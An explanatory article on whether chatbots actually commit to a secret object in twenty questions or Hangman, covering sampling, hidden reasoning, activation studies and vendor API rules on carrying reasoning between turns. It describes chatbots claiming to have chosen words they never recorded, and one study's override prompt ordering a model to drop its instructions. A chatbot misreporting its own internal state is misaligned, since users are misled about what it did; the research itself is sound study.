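# Can Hidden Reasoning and Memory Let a Chatbot Commit to a Choice?

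## What does the twenty-questions argument claim about chatbots?

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking at most twenty yes-or-no questions. When a chatbot plays the first role, it typically says it has thought of something, gives sensible answers, and at the end names an object that fits them all. Usually, it has not chosen that object in any form before the reply that names it.

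Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) wanted a way to talk about chatbots that did not treat them as human. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, they argue that a chatbot does not settle on being one particular character, just as it does not settle on an object, such as a lamp or a teapot, when it plays twenty questions.

The same gap could spoil more serious exercises, such as a medical student's practice with a chatbot that plays a patient with a hidden illness. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in its experiments. Many chatbots can now produce hidden reasoning before a reply, and some keep private notes for later use. Whether an object written down in either place counts as a choice depends on what the 2023 argument claims, and that in turn depends on how a chatbot produces text.

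### Tokens, context and sampling

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The sequence w₁ … wₙ is called the context, and it includes all the text the model reads when it predicts the next token.

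The program around the model still has to pick one token from this distribution, and it usually does so by sampling, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. If the context ends with "The object was a" and the model assigns 40 per cent to "lamp", 25 per cent to "clock", 10 per cent to "spoon" and the rest to other tokens, the program will draw "lamp" about four times in ten. The program adds the drawn token to the context, the model computes new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the program takes the token with the highest score, so in principle the same context gives the same reply every time.

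To turn this into a conversation, developers place the model in a program that alternates between user and model. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The program starts the context with a passage, hidden from the user, that describes the role the chatbot should play, then adds each message and reply. So the context is already longer than the transcript, which is the part of the conversation the user can see.

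Nothing else normally passes from one turn to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, do not change during use, and that no stored variables carry the history from one call to the next. The text that the program sends must therefore contain everything the next call needs. A chatbot seems to remember the last exchange because the program sends it again, out of the user's sight.

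The argument depends mainly on the model assigning exactly the same probabilities whenever the context is exactly the same. Any difference between two replies to the same context therefore comes from the random draw.

### The argument from regeneration

A user tells the chatbot to think of an object without saying what it is. A human player would pick something and stick to it. The chatbot replies that it has an object in mind, but the tokens this adds to the context don't name one. The model then generates each answer to fit the earlier ones. Shanahan and colleagues describe the objects that fit all the answers so far as existing "in superposition". They borrow the term from quantum physics, but mean only a distribution over possibilities. Each new answer rules out some of the objects.

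Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the chatbot from an honest player by regenerating its reply. Many chat interfaces have this feature, which discards a reply and has the model produce another from the same context. When the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits them equally well. A player who had thought of an object at the start would name the same one both times, so the chatbot had not chosen an object at the start.

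Shanahan and colleagues describe no experiment and give no counts of how often the object changes. Their reasoning does not need many cases, because the two replies start from the same context. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a stricter version with a secret number between 1 and 10. The program runs every game at temperature zero until the user asks for the number, so that all the games are identical up to that point, and samples only the final reply. If the numbers differ, no game can have held a run-specific choice beforehand, meaning one that can differ between two runs with identical transcripts.

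Consistent answers during the game do not show that a chatbot chose an object and kept to it. Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) included twenty questions in a set of test games at Google, described in *Multi-Turn Puzzles*. The model has to select a secret noun from a list of 80 to 100 words and answer up to twenty questions about it, and it loses if and only if one answer contradicts an earlier one. In one comparison of three related Google models, the largest, Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 95.5 per cent and the cheapest, Flash-Lite, scored 82.5. A model that never selected a noun could score 100, because only contradictions count against it. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a target that changes from an Arctic bear to a panda while every answer stays true of both animals. Shkolnikov doubts that a target the model names later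 can reveal what it held earlier, but the answers alone would be inconclusive even if it could.

If regenerating a reply changes the object, nothing had fixed it, but getting the same object every time shows much less. Shanahan and colleagues use regeneration elsewhere in their paper to tell invented claims from mistaken ones. A chatbot that makes things up will vary its story between attempts, but one whose training data stopped before the 2022 football World Cup may name France as champions every time, because the outdated fact is stored in its parameters. A preference for one object can be stored there too. When Baldelli and colleagues had models host the word game Hangman and then asked for the secret word, GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI, overwhelmingly answered "planet". A user who regenerated that reply and got "planet" five times would learn that the model favours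 the word, but not whether it had chosen it in that game.

### A classroom version

Eugenio Tufino, a physicist at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, has turned the observation into a web game for students, described in *Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026). The game has ten questions instead of twenty, covers only physical objects and has the chatbot briefly justify each answer. Tufino tells the model in its instructions that it is thinking of an object, but the program stores none. Students first play an ordinary game. After they finish, the interface lets them return to any earlier question and ask it again, as often as they like, with the model reading the same history.

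Tufino documents a game played with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model answered that its object was man-made and, in reply to the second question, that it was relatively small. The player eventually arrived at a lamp. The player then went back to the second question, and sixteen attempts produced "Yes" fourteen times and "No" twice, with reasons ranging from "compact enough to be carried" to "typically too large". The player continued from one of the "No" answers. This time the object was not fixed in place, carried people and had four wheels, and the game ended with a car.

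The fourteen-to-two split proves little by itself, because "relatively small" is vague and a human with a lamp in mind might waver over it too. The car is better evidence, because nobody thinking of a lamp would agree that it has four wheels. Tufino wrote the program so that it holds no object, so the game illustrates a mechanism that was already known. It does seem to correct a real misunderstanding. Teachers at his preliminary workshops kept asking how the model decides which object to pick at the beginning, after they had seen a first game split in two. Tufino calls this the "hidden variable" misconception, the assumption that a secret object is in memory from the start. He compares the chatbot's play with a "surprise version" of twenty questions described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the questions bring the object into being.

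### From the object to the character

Shanahan and colleagues compare the secret object in the game to the chatbot's character, or "simulacrum", which is the persona that the model's text expresses, as distinct from the model itself. Just as many objects fit the answers at any point in the game, many characters fit the conversation at any point in a chat. In their account, the chatbot never commits to one character but keeps a range of possible ones, which narrows as the dialogue goes on. They liken it to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied a part.

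They hedge this claim in two ways. They take no position on whether characters are explicitly represented anywhere inside the model, and they consider only the base model, before developers train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred replies. They call the effect of this training on their picture "unclear". Yet their example of a chatbot playing twenty questions is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had gone through that training, so the game illustrates the analogy with a kind of system they were less sure it fits.

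The preprint dates from May 2023. *Nature* accepted the paper on 14 September 2023, after peer review, and published it online on 8 November as *Role-play with large language models*. The abstracts of the two versions are almost identical and make the same claims. Both present role-play as a way to describe apparent deception and apparent self-awareness without ascribing to models human characteristics that they lack. Neither abstract mentions twenty questions, which appears in the body of the preprint with a footnote on the limits of what the game can prove.

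### The footnote

"This shortcoming is easily overcome, of course," Shanahan and colleagues write, and name two ways to do it. The chatbot might record a specific object in an internal monologue hidden from the user, or in encoded form in the visible dialogue.

The encoded record is the easier of the two to trace. Before the first question, the chatbot prints "ynzc", which is "lamp" with every letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet. The string becomes part of the transcript, so the program automatically sends it to the model again at every turn. However, a user can decode it, and the model has to decode it correctly each time it answers. The hidden monologue conceals the object better, but the choice survives only if the program puts the monologue back into the context at the next turn, a condition Shanahan and colleagues do not discuss.

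Read with its footnote, the argument concerns chatbots that have written nothing down. It gives no reason to think that a language model couldn't stick to an object written in its context. In the footnote, Shanahan and colleagues show how to repair the game, but they don't discuss the analogy there and leave open whether a similar record could keep a character fixed.

### Four conditions for a commitment

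"Easily overcome" needs a standard, since a chatbot can write down an object and still play no differently from one that has none. In the minimal sense that matters for the game, a chatbot has committed itself to a choice when four things hold:

1. The chatbot makes the choice before the questions about it begin.
2. The choice reaches the later turns, so that the model has it available when it produces each answer.
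3. The answers depend on the choice. Had the object been a different one, the answers would have differed wherever the two objects do.
4. The choice stays the same unless the chatbot deliberately revises it.

The definitions of Baldelli and colleagues already contain much of this. In the tasks they study, the chatbot must first privately choose a secret, and a fixed rule must then determine each reply from the secret and the conversation so far. They call a chatbot consistent if there is a single secret for which the rule would give all its replies. A chatbot that improvises can pass this test. If it avoids contradictions and names a lamp at the end of the game, all its answers match a lamp, although the lamp played no part in producing them. Commitment therefore needs separate conditions for when the choice is made and whether it influences the answers. A person can also fail the second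 condition, for example by writing "lamp" on a slip of paper before the game and then answering on a whim.

Allowing deliberate revision matters little in twenty questions, where the rules forbid any change, but it matters for a chatbot that carries out a plan over several days and may have good reason to drop it. The condition rules out only changes that nobody decided on, as when a record is lost and the next draw produces a new object. None of the four conditions requires beliefs, intentions or a promise to anyone.

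Suppose a user plays a short game with a chatbot that has no private notes. The chatbot says it has an object in mind. The user asks whether it is alive (no), whether it would fit in a shoebox (yes) and whether it runs on electricity (yes), then gives up, and the chatbot names a torch. When the user regenerates the reply, the chatbot names a calculator. The word "torch" entered the context only in the final reply, so the game fails the requirement that the choice come first, and there was no earlier choice to carry forward or keep the same. The answers did not depend on the torch either, because they came before it and narrowed down what the model could plausibly name.

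A chatbot with a private note could write "torch" there before the first question, and the choice would reach later turns if the program added the note to the context every time. This wouldn't guarantee that the model answers according to the note or leaves it unchanged. Asked whether people use the object for sums, the model might still say "yes" because that fits its earlier answers. Or it might later overwrite the note with "calculator", with nothing in its text to explain the change.

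On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 to host a game of Hangman. Its interface displays a summary of the model's hidden reasoning, and in the first turn the secret word in the summary was "GALAXY". The chatbot showed six blanks. When they asked whether there was an "A", the word in the second summary was "JUNGLE", and the chatbot replied that there was no "A", although "GALAXY" has two. A summary is not the full reasoning, but Baldelli and colleagues attribute the switch to the interface discarding the model's reasoning, and the first word with it, after each turn.

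## Can a chatbot hold a choice it has not written down?

Gemini's reasoning contained a word, which the interface then discarded. In many games, the chatbot says it has thought of an object, but no text names it. The object might still be represented in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. Some pattern among them could stand for a lamp without the word "lamp" ever appearing.

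### The state after "DONE"

Shkolnikov examines what determines a hidden choice. In his game, the model is asked to choose a secret number and must reply only "DONE". Training has already set the model's parameters, so its activations after reading this exchange depend only on the tokens in it. Let T be the text so far, and let S = F(T) be all the activations that the network F computes from it. If some feature of S amounts to a choice c, then c = g(S) = g(F(T)), whatever rule g picks out that feature. Two games with the same prompt and the same "DONE" have the same T, and therefore the same S and the same c.

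The state may contain a choice, but if the text T is the same in two games, that choice cannot be 3 in one and 7 in the other. Programs often store activations between turns to avoid computing them twice, but these are also computed from T, so they add no information. Chance enters only when the program draws a token, which then becomes part of the text.

Requiring the reply "DONE" prevents the model's wording from influencing which object it favours. If the model could phrase its reply freely, one game might open with "Okay, I've got one" and another with "Sure, ready when you are". The model's states may then differ too, and it could lean towards a lamp after one phrase and a clock after the other. The wording would be an accidental version of the encoded record that Shanahan and colleagues propose in their footnote. Any two games with the same transcript would still have the same object.

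If the user later asks for the number and the model answers "7", the question is now part of the text, so the answer comes from a new state. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of taking such an answer as evidence that the 7 was there earlier. Setting the temperature to zero does not avoid the error, because a deterministic reply is still a reply to the later question. Similarly, a model that explains why it chose 7 may be justifying a number already in the text, with reasons that may have played no part in the choice.

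### Ten options and a scripted game

Shkolnikov tested this on two models whose parameters anyone can download, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. Open parameters let him read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from many replies. Each model saw ten numbered options, each a two-digit number, and was told to choose one secretly. His program filled in the model's reply, "DONE", and its yes-or-no answers to the five questions that followed. At six points in the game, the program copied the conversation and asked, in the copy, which option the model had chosen.

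With no choice in the context, the models' answers scattered across the ten options. In a comparison game, the instructions included the line "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then put about 99.9 per cent of their answer probability on option 8, and when Shkolnikov asked which number the label stood for, both gave the right one in all 160 cases. When he had the program sample a choice at random and place it in the context, the models preferred that choice in about 99 per cent of the copies. Their explanations also fitted whatever choice was in the context, and where Shkolnikov had supplied a reason (that the option was even-numbered), the models gave that reason.

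Much of this contrast comes from the design, because games with identical text cannot hold a choice specific to one run, and a model can be expected to repeat a line from its instructions. The experiment did show that neither model had an overwhelming favourite among the ten options, which could not be known from the design alone. It cannot show whether a model would have played the game according to option 8, the third condition for a commitment, because the program wrote all the yes-or-no answers. Two of those answers also ruled out every option except 8, so a model that named option 8 at the end could have worked it out by elimination.

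### Drift in the answers to a repeated question

The comparison games were partly a reply to Luo and colleagues, who had interpreted the same kind of late answer as a belief the model had held all along. In their study, one model receives ten numbers between 0 and 99, or ten named things, and is told to pick one secretly. A second model asks it yes-or-no questions. After every turn, Luo and colleagues copy the conversation and, in the copy, ask the first model for the index (0 to 9) of its target, so the probe never enters the game itself. They treat the probabilities the model assigns to the ten indices as its "belief state". The drift rate is the number of times the most probable index changes from one turn to the next, divided by the number of turns.

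With numbers, the top index changed on 17 per cent of turns for ByteDance's Seed-1.6, the lowest rate, and on every turn for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With named things, it changed on 11 to 38 per cent of turns. In nearly all dialogues it changed at least once. Luo and colleagues set the answering model's temperature to zero wherever they could, so for most models chance in the replies does not explain the changes.

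Shkolnikov objects that the model answers each probe from a different text, one turn longer than the last and ending with the probe. A changed answer therefore shows that the model now favours something else, not that a target existed and then moved. He reran the test with the override that Luo and colleagues had used, in which a privileged user orders the model to drop its other instructions and state the index. The answers drifted about as much as in their study when the context held no choice, but the drift rate fell to essentially zero when it held one. He had registered the design in advance. He reports that he first used the wrong version of the override and had to collect those data again, and that he withdrew one earlier interpretation of the results. Luo and colleagues had also found that targets shift unless the model's selection is in the context, so the two studies agree on the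 facts and differ over how to describe them.

Shkolnikov seems right about the interpretation, since the probe cannot distinguish a lost target from one that never existed. But the drift rates rule out a possibility his argument leaves open, that a model had one favourite in each list and returned to it at every turn. Its drift rate would then have been zero. Instead, the preference usually changed as the conversation grew, so it could not have served as a choice even within a single game.

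Reasoning did not reliably reduce drift. On the number task, the versions of Seed-1.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 that reason before replying drifted more than the plain versions (29 per cent against 17 for Seed-1.6, and 54 against 38 for DeepSeek-V3.1), while the reasoning version of Claude drifted less. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models overthink a simple task. A more important cause may be that a reasoning model can write new reasoning for each probe, and may arrive at a different index each time.

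Luo and colleagues also tried to remove the drift by training Qwen-2.5-14B with a penalty whenever its probabilities at a later probe differed from those at the first. The drift rate fell from 37 to 14 per cent, but the index still changed at least once in 95 per cent of dialogues. Even if this had removed all the drift, the model would have had a fixed preference rather than making a new choice in each game, because the same list and opening would always have led to the same index.

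### An impossibility theorem

Baldelli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without looking inside the network. At turn t, the user sends message xₜ and the chatbot replies with yₜ, so the public history is Hₜ = (x₁, y₁, …, xₜ, yₜ). A public-only agent is a chatbot whose reply depends on the earlier history Hₜ₋₁, the new message xₜ, and nothing else that varies between runs: yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where π is the distribution from which the chatbot draws its reply. The secret s comes from a set D, and the correct reply is R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where R is the game's fixed rule. In Hangman, D is a dictionary and R gives the positions of the guessed letter.

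According to their theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both hidden-state consistency and public underdetermination. Hidden-state consistency means consistency with a single secret. Public underdetermination requires that the history still fit at least one other secret at every turn before the rules of the task settle which secret it is.

A dictionary containing only "cat" and "cot" is enough to illustrate the proof. The chatbot shows three blanks, and the player guesses the letter A. If the secret is "cat", the chatbot must fill in the middle blank, and if it is "cot", the chatbot must say that there is no A. A public-only agent gets the same input in both cases, so it fills in the blank with the same probability p. But p must be 1 to be consistent with "cat" and 0 to be consistent with "cot". If p = 0.5, the agent is wrong half the time, whichever word is the secret. The general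 proof has the same form. As long as two secrets fit the history, some question has a different correct answer for each, and the agent must answer it from a single distribution. The chatbot could avoid the problem by printing "cat" in its first reply, but then the history would reveal the word.

### A chatbot that always picks "cat"

Baldelli and colleagues do not consider a chatbot that plays every game as though the word were "cat". This chatbot is a public-only agent because its replies depend only on the transcript. It is consistent by the definition because all its replies match "cat". Until the player guesses A or O, the transcript fits "cot" equally well, so it does not determine the word. The chatbot therefore has both properties that, according to the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee.

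The proof has a gap where it moves from "the transcript fits 'cot'" to "the secret might be 'cot'". A player who knows nothing about the chatbot cannot tell these apart, but for this chatbot the secret is never "cot", and p = 1 is correct every time. The proof concludes that consistency must fail "for some secret", which is true here only of a secret that never occurs. The improvising chatbot that never contradicts itself is a second counterexample, since it also passes the consistency test.

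Both examples are consistent with a narrower claim, that a public-only agent cannot hold a run-specific choice that stays out of the transcript. Suppose the chatbot draws its secret word at random before the first guess, so that two games with the same transcript could have different words. The correct reply to the letter A then depends on the draw, but a public-only agent's reply depends only on the transcript. Shkolnikov's argument leads to the same conclusion.

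Real chatbots can come close to the constant chatbot, which always makes the same choice. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret words, GPT-OSS-20B most often named "python" and Qwen3-235B leaned towards "apple". In the simulated-patient exercise, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B both strongly preferred sarcoidosis, an uncommon inflammatory disease. A medical student who practised twice with either model would have a good first guess at the diagnosis the second time. Such chatbots could vary their word by making it depend on the exact wording of the user's opening message, but identical openings would still produce the same word.

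If a chatbot played "cat" in every game, it would nearly meet the standard for a commitment. The word would be in place before the questions, remain available and unchanged at every turn, and determine the answers. But training would have fixed the word once for all users, so it is doubtful that the chatbot would be choosing anything in this game. Current models do not behave this way. Despite its preference for "planet", GPT-OSS-120B without private notes confirmed the word it revealed and rejected the alternatives in only 12 per cent of its Hangman games.

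### Do the "yes" answers add up to one?

A user without access to a model's probabilities can still look for signs of a missing choice. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, use the fact that a player who has thought of one number between 1 and 10 must answer "yes" to exactly one of ten questions. Over many games, with an honest player,

P(yes to "Is it 1?") + P(yes to "Is it 2?") + … + P(yes to "Is it 10?") = 1.

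If someone picks 7 in 30 per cent of games, 3 in 20 per cent, and each of the other eight numbers in 6.25 per cent, the distribution is uneven, but the ten probabilities still add up to 0.3 + 0.2 + 8 × 0.0625 = 1. A player who always says "no" gets a sum of 0, which is inconsistent with having chosen a number from 1 to 10.

Huang and colleagues asked each model each of the ten questions 200 times, always from the same opening. Seven of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, never said "yes", so their sums were 0. LLaMA-3.1-405B had the highest sum, 1.195, with 239 "yes" answers where an honest player would give about 200. The small LLaMA-3.1-8B, at 0.980, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at 1.085, were closest to 1. Chance alone would typically move an honest player's sum by up to 0.07 either way, so both results are compatible with a sum of 1. The models said "yes" most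 often to 7.

GPT-4o's good result did not survive a change of range. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with the same version of the model and different quantities of numbers to choose from:

| Numbers to choose from | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of "yes" rates | 0 | 2.180 | 1.600 | 0.920 | 2.025 | 1.085 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.005 |

With three numbers, the model said "yes" to 436 of 600 questions, more than twice as often as an honest player would. With twenty, it almost never said "yes". The sum of 1.085 for ten numbers seems to fall where the model shifts from too many "yes" answers to too few.

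Huang and colleagues treat a sum near 1 as good performance, but a chatbot with no number could score exactly 1 by saying "yes" to each question with a probability of one tenth. If it also adjusted its odds during the game, saying "yes" to 3 with a probability of one ninth after a "no" to 7, its games would be statistically indistinguishable from those of a player who had picked a random number and kept to it. The difference appears only in a fork test, where someone copies a conversation at one point and asks about a different number in each copy. With ten copies, a player with a number says "yes" in exactly one. The improviser does so about 39 per cent of the time, says "yes" in none of them 35 per cent of the time, and in two or more otherwise. A sum of 1 is therefore no evidence that a model has a number, although a sum far from 1 is good evidence that it doesn't.

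Huang and colleagues gave the reasoning models no turn in which to choose a number. They wrote the assistant's opening reply themselves ("Got it! I've thought of an integer between 1 and 10."), so the models could begin to reason only when the question arrived. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.640, o3-mini 0.205, o4-mini 0.030 and QwQ-32B 0.005, and Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not improve performance. These low sums show how models respond when given a false statement about their own past, but they leave open whether a model that had reasoned about its choice could have kept to it.

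Two other games by Huang and colleagues are less clear-cut. In the yes-no game, a model imagines an object and answers up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, most often after 20 to 30 questions. GPT-4o did so in 173, most often after 30 to 40. Huang and colleagues infer that the models check each answer against the earlier ones, which becomes harder as the list grows, instead of consulting an imagined object. That is plausible, but a player with an object in mind could also make mistakes, such as misjudging whether it is denser than glass, and Huang and colleagues report no human scores for comparison. The 27 games in which GPT-4o did not contradict itself don't show that it had an object in mind either.

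In the other game, a number trick, the model is told to think of four numbers, then copy, rotate and discard them. The steps guarantee that the last two numbers match, whatever the first four were. DeepSeek-R1 did best, naming a matching pair in 59 of 150 trials. The number was 7 in 48 of those, and a model can pass by giving its most frequent answer twice.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may produce sums closer to 1. More recent systems still claim choices they have not made. When Baldelli and colleagues tried Hangman on commercial chatbots in November 2025, GPT-5.1 showed five blanks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven, and both answered the question about the letter "A" as readily as Gemini did. When pressed to be completely honest, all three admitted that no word was written down. But the question had urged them to admit it, and a late admission is no better evidence of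 an earlier state than a late claim. Shkolnikov's results for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 are stronger evidence, though he did not use the sum test. A more capable model's "yes" rates might sum to 1, but the model still would not hold a number, because the equation S = F(T) applies to strong and weak models alike.

### What activations add

The equation does allow for unspoken patterns that are the same in every run, and researchers who study activations directly have found some. The July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's output at that point and every later point in the text. It averages these effects over a thousand sample texts to separate the model's general disposition to produce a word from the effects of a particular context.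 Partway through a text, the lens gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say.

A companion summary, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude, the company's model, to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before Claude answered "soccer", "Soccer" was at the top of the lens's list. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with an equally strong one for "Rugby" and changed nothing else, Claude named rugby, so the pattern was a cause of the answer. In another experiment, they told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange", although nothing about fruit appeared in the output.

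The sport experiment resembles twenty questions less than it seems to, because the researchers read the activations immediately before the answer, when the request to name a sport was already in the context. The pattern may have been the beginning of a reply rather than a choice held since the model was asked to think of a sport. The copying experiment is better evidence of holding, since the fruit stayed active while the model wrote about something else. In neither experiment did the model have to keep a secret through a series of questions over several turns. The lens is also imperfect, as the paper acknowledges, and its basic form detects only concepts that correspond to a single token.

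Studies of when a chatbot settles on an answer suggest that it does so late. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, a question and two documents that supported incompatible answers. They averaged the model's activations over the cases where it answered from each document and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new case's position along this direction almost perfectly predicted which document the answer came from. Pushing the activations along the direction raised the share of answers based on the second document from 51.5 to 74.7 per cent, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 32.2 per cent. A random direction had almost no effect. The signal was strongest around the tokens of the answer and much weaker at the end of the prompt, so in this model, at least, the decision became readable mostly as the model wrote it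 down. In a second small model, Gemma 3 1B, the signal was similar but pushing the activations changed few answers.

A preference can also settle slightly before the answer appears. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had Qwen3-4B write several lines before giving a verdict on simple arithmetic, such as whether a sum was even. At each token they compared the probabilities of the two possible verdicts. They counted the preference as settled once it reached about 88 per cent for the eventual verdict and did not reverse. This happened on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict became readable, and it happened for wrong verdicts too. They call this commitment but limit the claim to the model's preference between specified wordings. Shifting that preference by changing the model's activations did not reliably change the verdict. Unlike a secret object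 in twenty questions, the arithmetic problem was in the text throughout.

### A leaning and a choice

All of these patterns come from the text that the model has read. If a hundred users send Claude the same request to think of a sport, the lens should show the same list each time, with "Soccer" at the top, even in conversations where sampling then produces "tennis". This prediction follows from S = F(T), but Anthropic does not report testing it. Such a state is a leaning that the model recomputes whenever it reads the same text. If a model would answer "7" in 30 per cent of cases and "3" in 20, the state contains those odds in every game, rather than a 7 in some games and a 3 in others. The number is determined only when the program draws it.

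A leaning can be strong, and it can cause what the model says next, as the switch from soccer to rugby shows. But it isn't specific to one conversation, and it can change when the next question adds text, as Luo and colleagues' drift rates illustrate.

In the rugby experiment, the altered and unaltered runs had the same text up to the answer but different activations, because the researchers had changed them by hand. For that moment, the model had an unwritten sport that the transcript did not determine, and it answered accordingly. The network can evidently use an unwritten sport when someone puts one there, but an ordinary chat program never puts one there. The only differences it introduces between two runs are the tokens it draws, and each of those is written down somewhere, whether or not the user can see it.

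## Does a choice made in hidden reasoning reach the next turn?

When a user starts a game of twenty questions with a reasoning model, the model may write "I'll go with an elephant" in its hidden reasoning and reply only that it is ready. The hidden reasoning then records a choice for that game before the first question. The choice reaches the next turn only if the program puts the reasoning back into the context, and many programs do not.

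### One game, two contexts

Let p be the hidden passage that describes the chatbot's role, and hₜ the hidden reasoning that the model writes at turn t, between the user's message xₜ and the visible reply yₜ. In this game x₁ asks the chatbot to think of something, h₁ contains the word "elephant", and y₁ is "Ready! Ask your first question." The user then asks whether it is alive (x₂) and whether it would fit in a shoebox (x₃). At the start of each turn, the model reads:

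| Turn | If the program drops earlier reasoning | If the program keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p, x₁ | p, x₁ |
| 2 | p, x₁, y₁, x₂ | p, x₁, h₁, y₁, x₂ |
| 3 | p, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃ | p, x₁, h₁, y₁, x₂, h₂, y₂, x₃ |

In both cases the word "elephant" is in the context while the model writes y₁, because h₁ comes earlier in the same turn. If the program drops the reasoning, the word is no longer in the context when x₂ arrives. The model would read the same text if h₁ had contained "teapot", so it would be equally likely to answer that the object is alive. If it names an elephant at the end of the game, it has made a new choice that happens to match the first.

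The model may also reason again at the second turn and pick another object. If it picks an elephant 40 per cent of the time when it starts afresh, the chance that it picks an elephant in all of the next four turns is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent. The answers already given would raise this chance by ruling out other objects.

The visible reply can reveal part of the choice. If y₁ had been "I've thought of an animal", the later answers would probably fit an animal, though not necessarily an elephant. In Hangman, the number of blanks shows the length of the word.

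If the program keeps the reasoning, h₁ stays in the context for the whole game. Two games with the same transcript can then have different objects, so the chatbot is no longer a public-only agent. The choice precedes the questions and reaches the later turns, so it meets the first two conditions for a commitment, but the model could still ignore it.

### Hangman in three chat apps

Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman on 25 November 2025 in the apps people were using at the time. In the Gemini game, the word changed from "GALAXY" in the first turn to "JUNGLE" in the second. The second summary of the reasoning describes making sure "to remain consistent with the word and not to change it", but the model had only just chosen "JUNGLE". Only the blanks in the transcript carried over from the first choice, and both words fit them.

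ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, showed no reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues explain that the model skips it for tasks that don't require it. The chatbot had probably not chosen a word when it told the player there was no "A". Claude Sonnet 4.5 used hidden reasoning and said its word did contain an "A". Its transcript does not show whether it chose a word in the first turn. If it did, the word probably did not reach the second turn under Anthropic's rules for that model.

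When Baldelli and colleagues challenged them, the chatbots offered ways to play properly. GPT-5.1 suggested writing a word into the conversation behind spoiler formatting, and Claude suggested writing it openly. Gemini proposed printing a hash, a code computed from the word, so the player could check at the end that the word had not changed. A hash would reveal a change but not prevent it, because nobody can recover the word from a good hash. The model would still need "GALAXY" itself somewhere in its context.

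Baldelli and colleagues print one game for each app, which is too few to estimate how often this happens. But one game in which Gemini's word changed is enough to show that the app did not reliably carry a secret from one turn to the next.

### OpenAI's changing rule

Developers publish more detailed rules for their application programming interfaces, or APIs, through which other companies' programs use their models. OpenAI described its original rule in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* in 2025, soon after it released o3 and o4-mini. At the second turn, the API removed the first turn's reasoning, even if the program had sent it back. OpenAI explained that it trained its models to produce their best output without that reasoning. That makes sense when a reply contains everything useful that the reasoning produced, but in a guessing game the reply leaves out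 the secret choice, which the model needs in later turns.

OpenAI made an exception for turns in which the model calls a tool, such as a weather service, and waits for the result. The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue from where it stopped. OpenAI found that returning this reasoning to the model improved results by about 3 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems.

As late as June 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* described the same rule, under which the API carried over the messages and replies but discarded the reasoning. By November 2026, OpenAI offered developers a setting called `reasoning.context`. With the value `current_turn`, the model reads only the reasoning from the turn in progress. With `all_turns`, it also reads reasoning from earlier turns. GPT-5.6 models use `all_turns` unless the developer changes it, and earlier models use `current_turn`.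 Of the GPT-6 models, OpenAI names only GPT-6.1 Sol as supporting `all_turns`, and it does not state that model's default. Developers can check the value in force in the API's response.

OpenAI's list of supported models may be incomplete. In the forum post *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a developer reported that GPT-5.4 accepted `all_turns` while GPT-5.2 returned an error. The developer did not report whether GPT-5.4 could then use its earlier reasoning.

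Even with `all_turns`, the API needs access to the earlier reasoning. OpenAI lets a program link each request to the previous response, attach it to a stored conversation, or send back the whole history. In the last case, the program receives and returns the reasoning in encrypted form, which it can't read. OpenAI keeps linked responses for 30 days by default. A program that returned to a game after five weeks might have to rebuild it from its own records, and if it had saved only the visible messages, the choice of the elephant would be lost.

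### Claude and the open models

Anthropic calls hidden reasoning "thinking" and returns it in separate blocks alongside the reply. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the newer Claude models keep the blocks from all earlier turns by default, while the older ones keep only those from the turn in progress. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* draws the line in the same place. The defaults in November 2026 were:

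| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Dropped |
| GPT-5.6 family | Kept |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Available with `all_turns`; default not stated |
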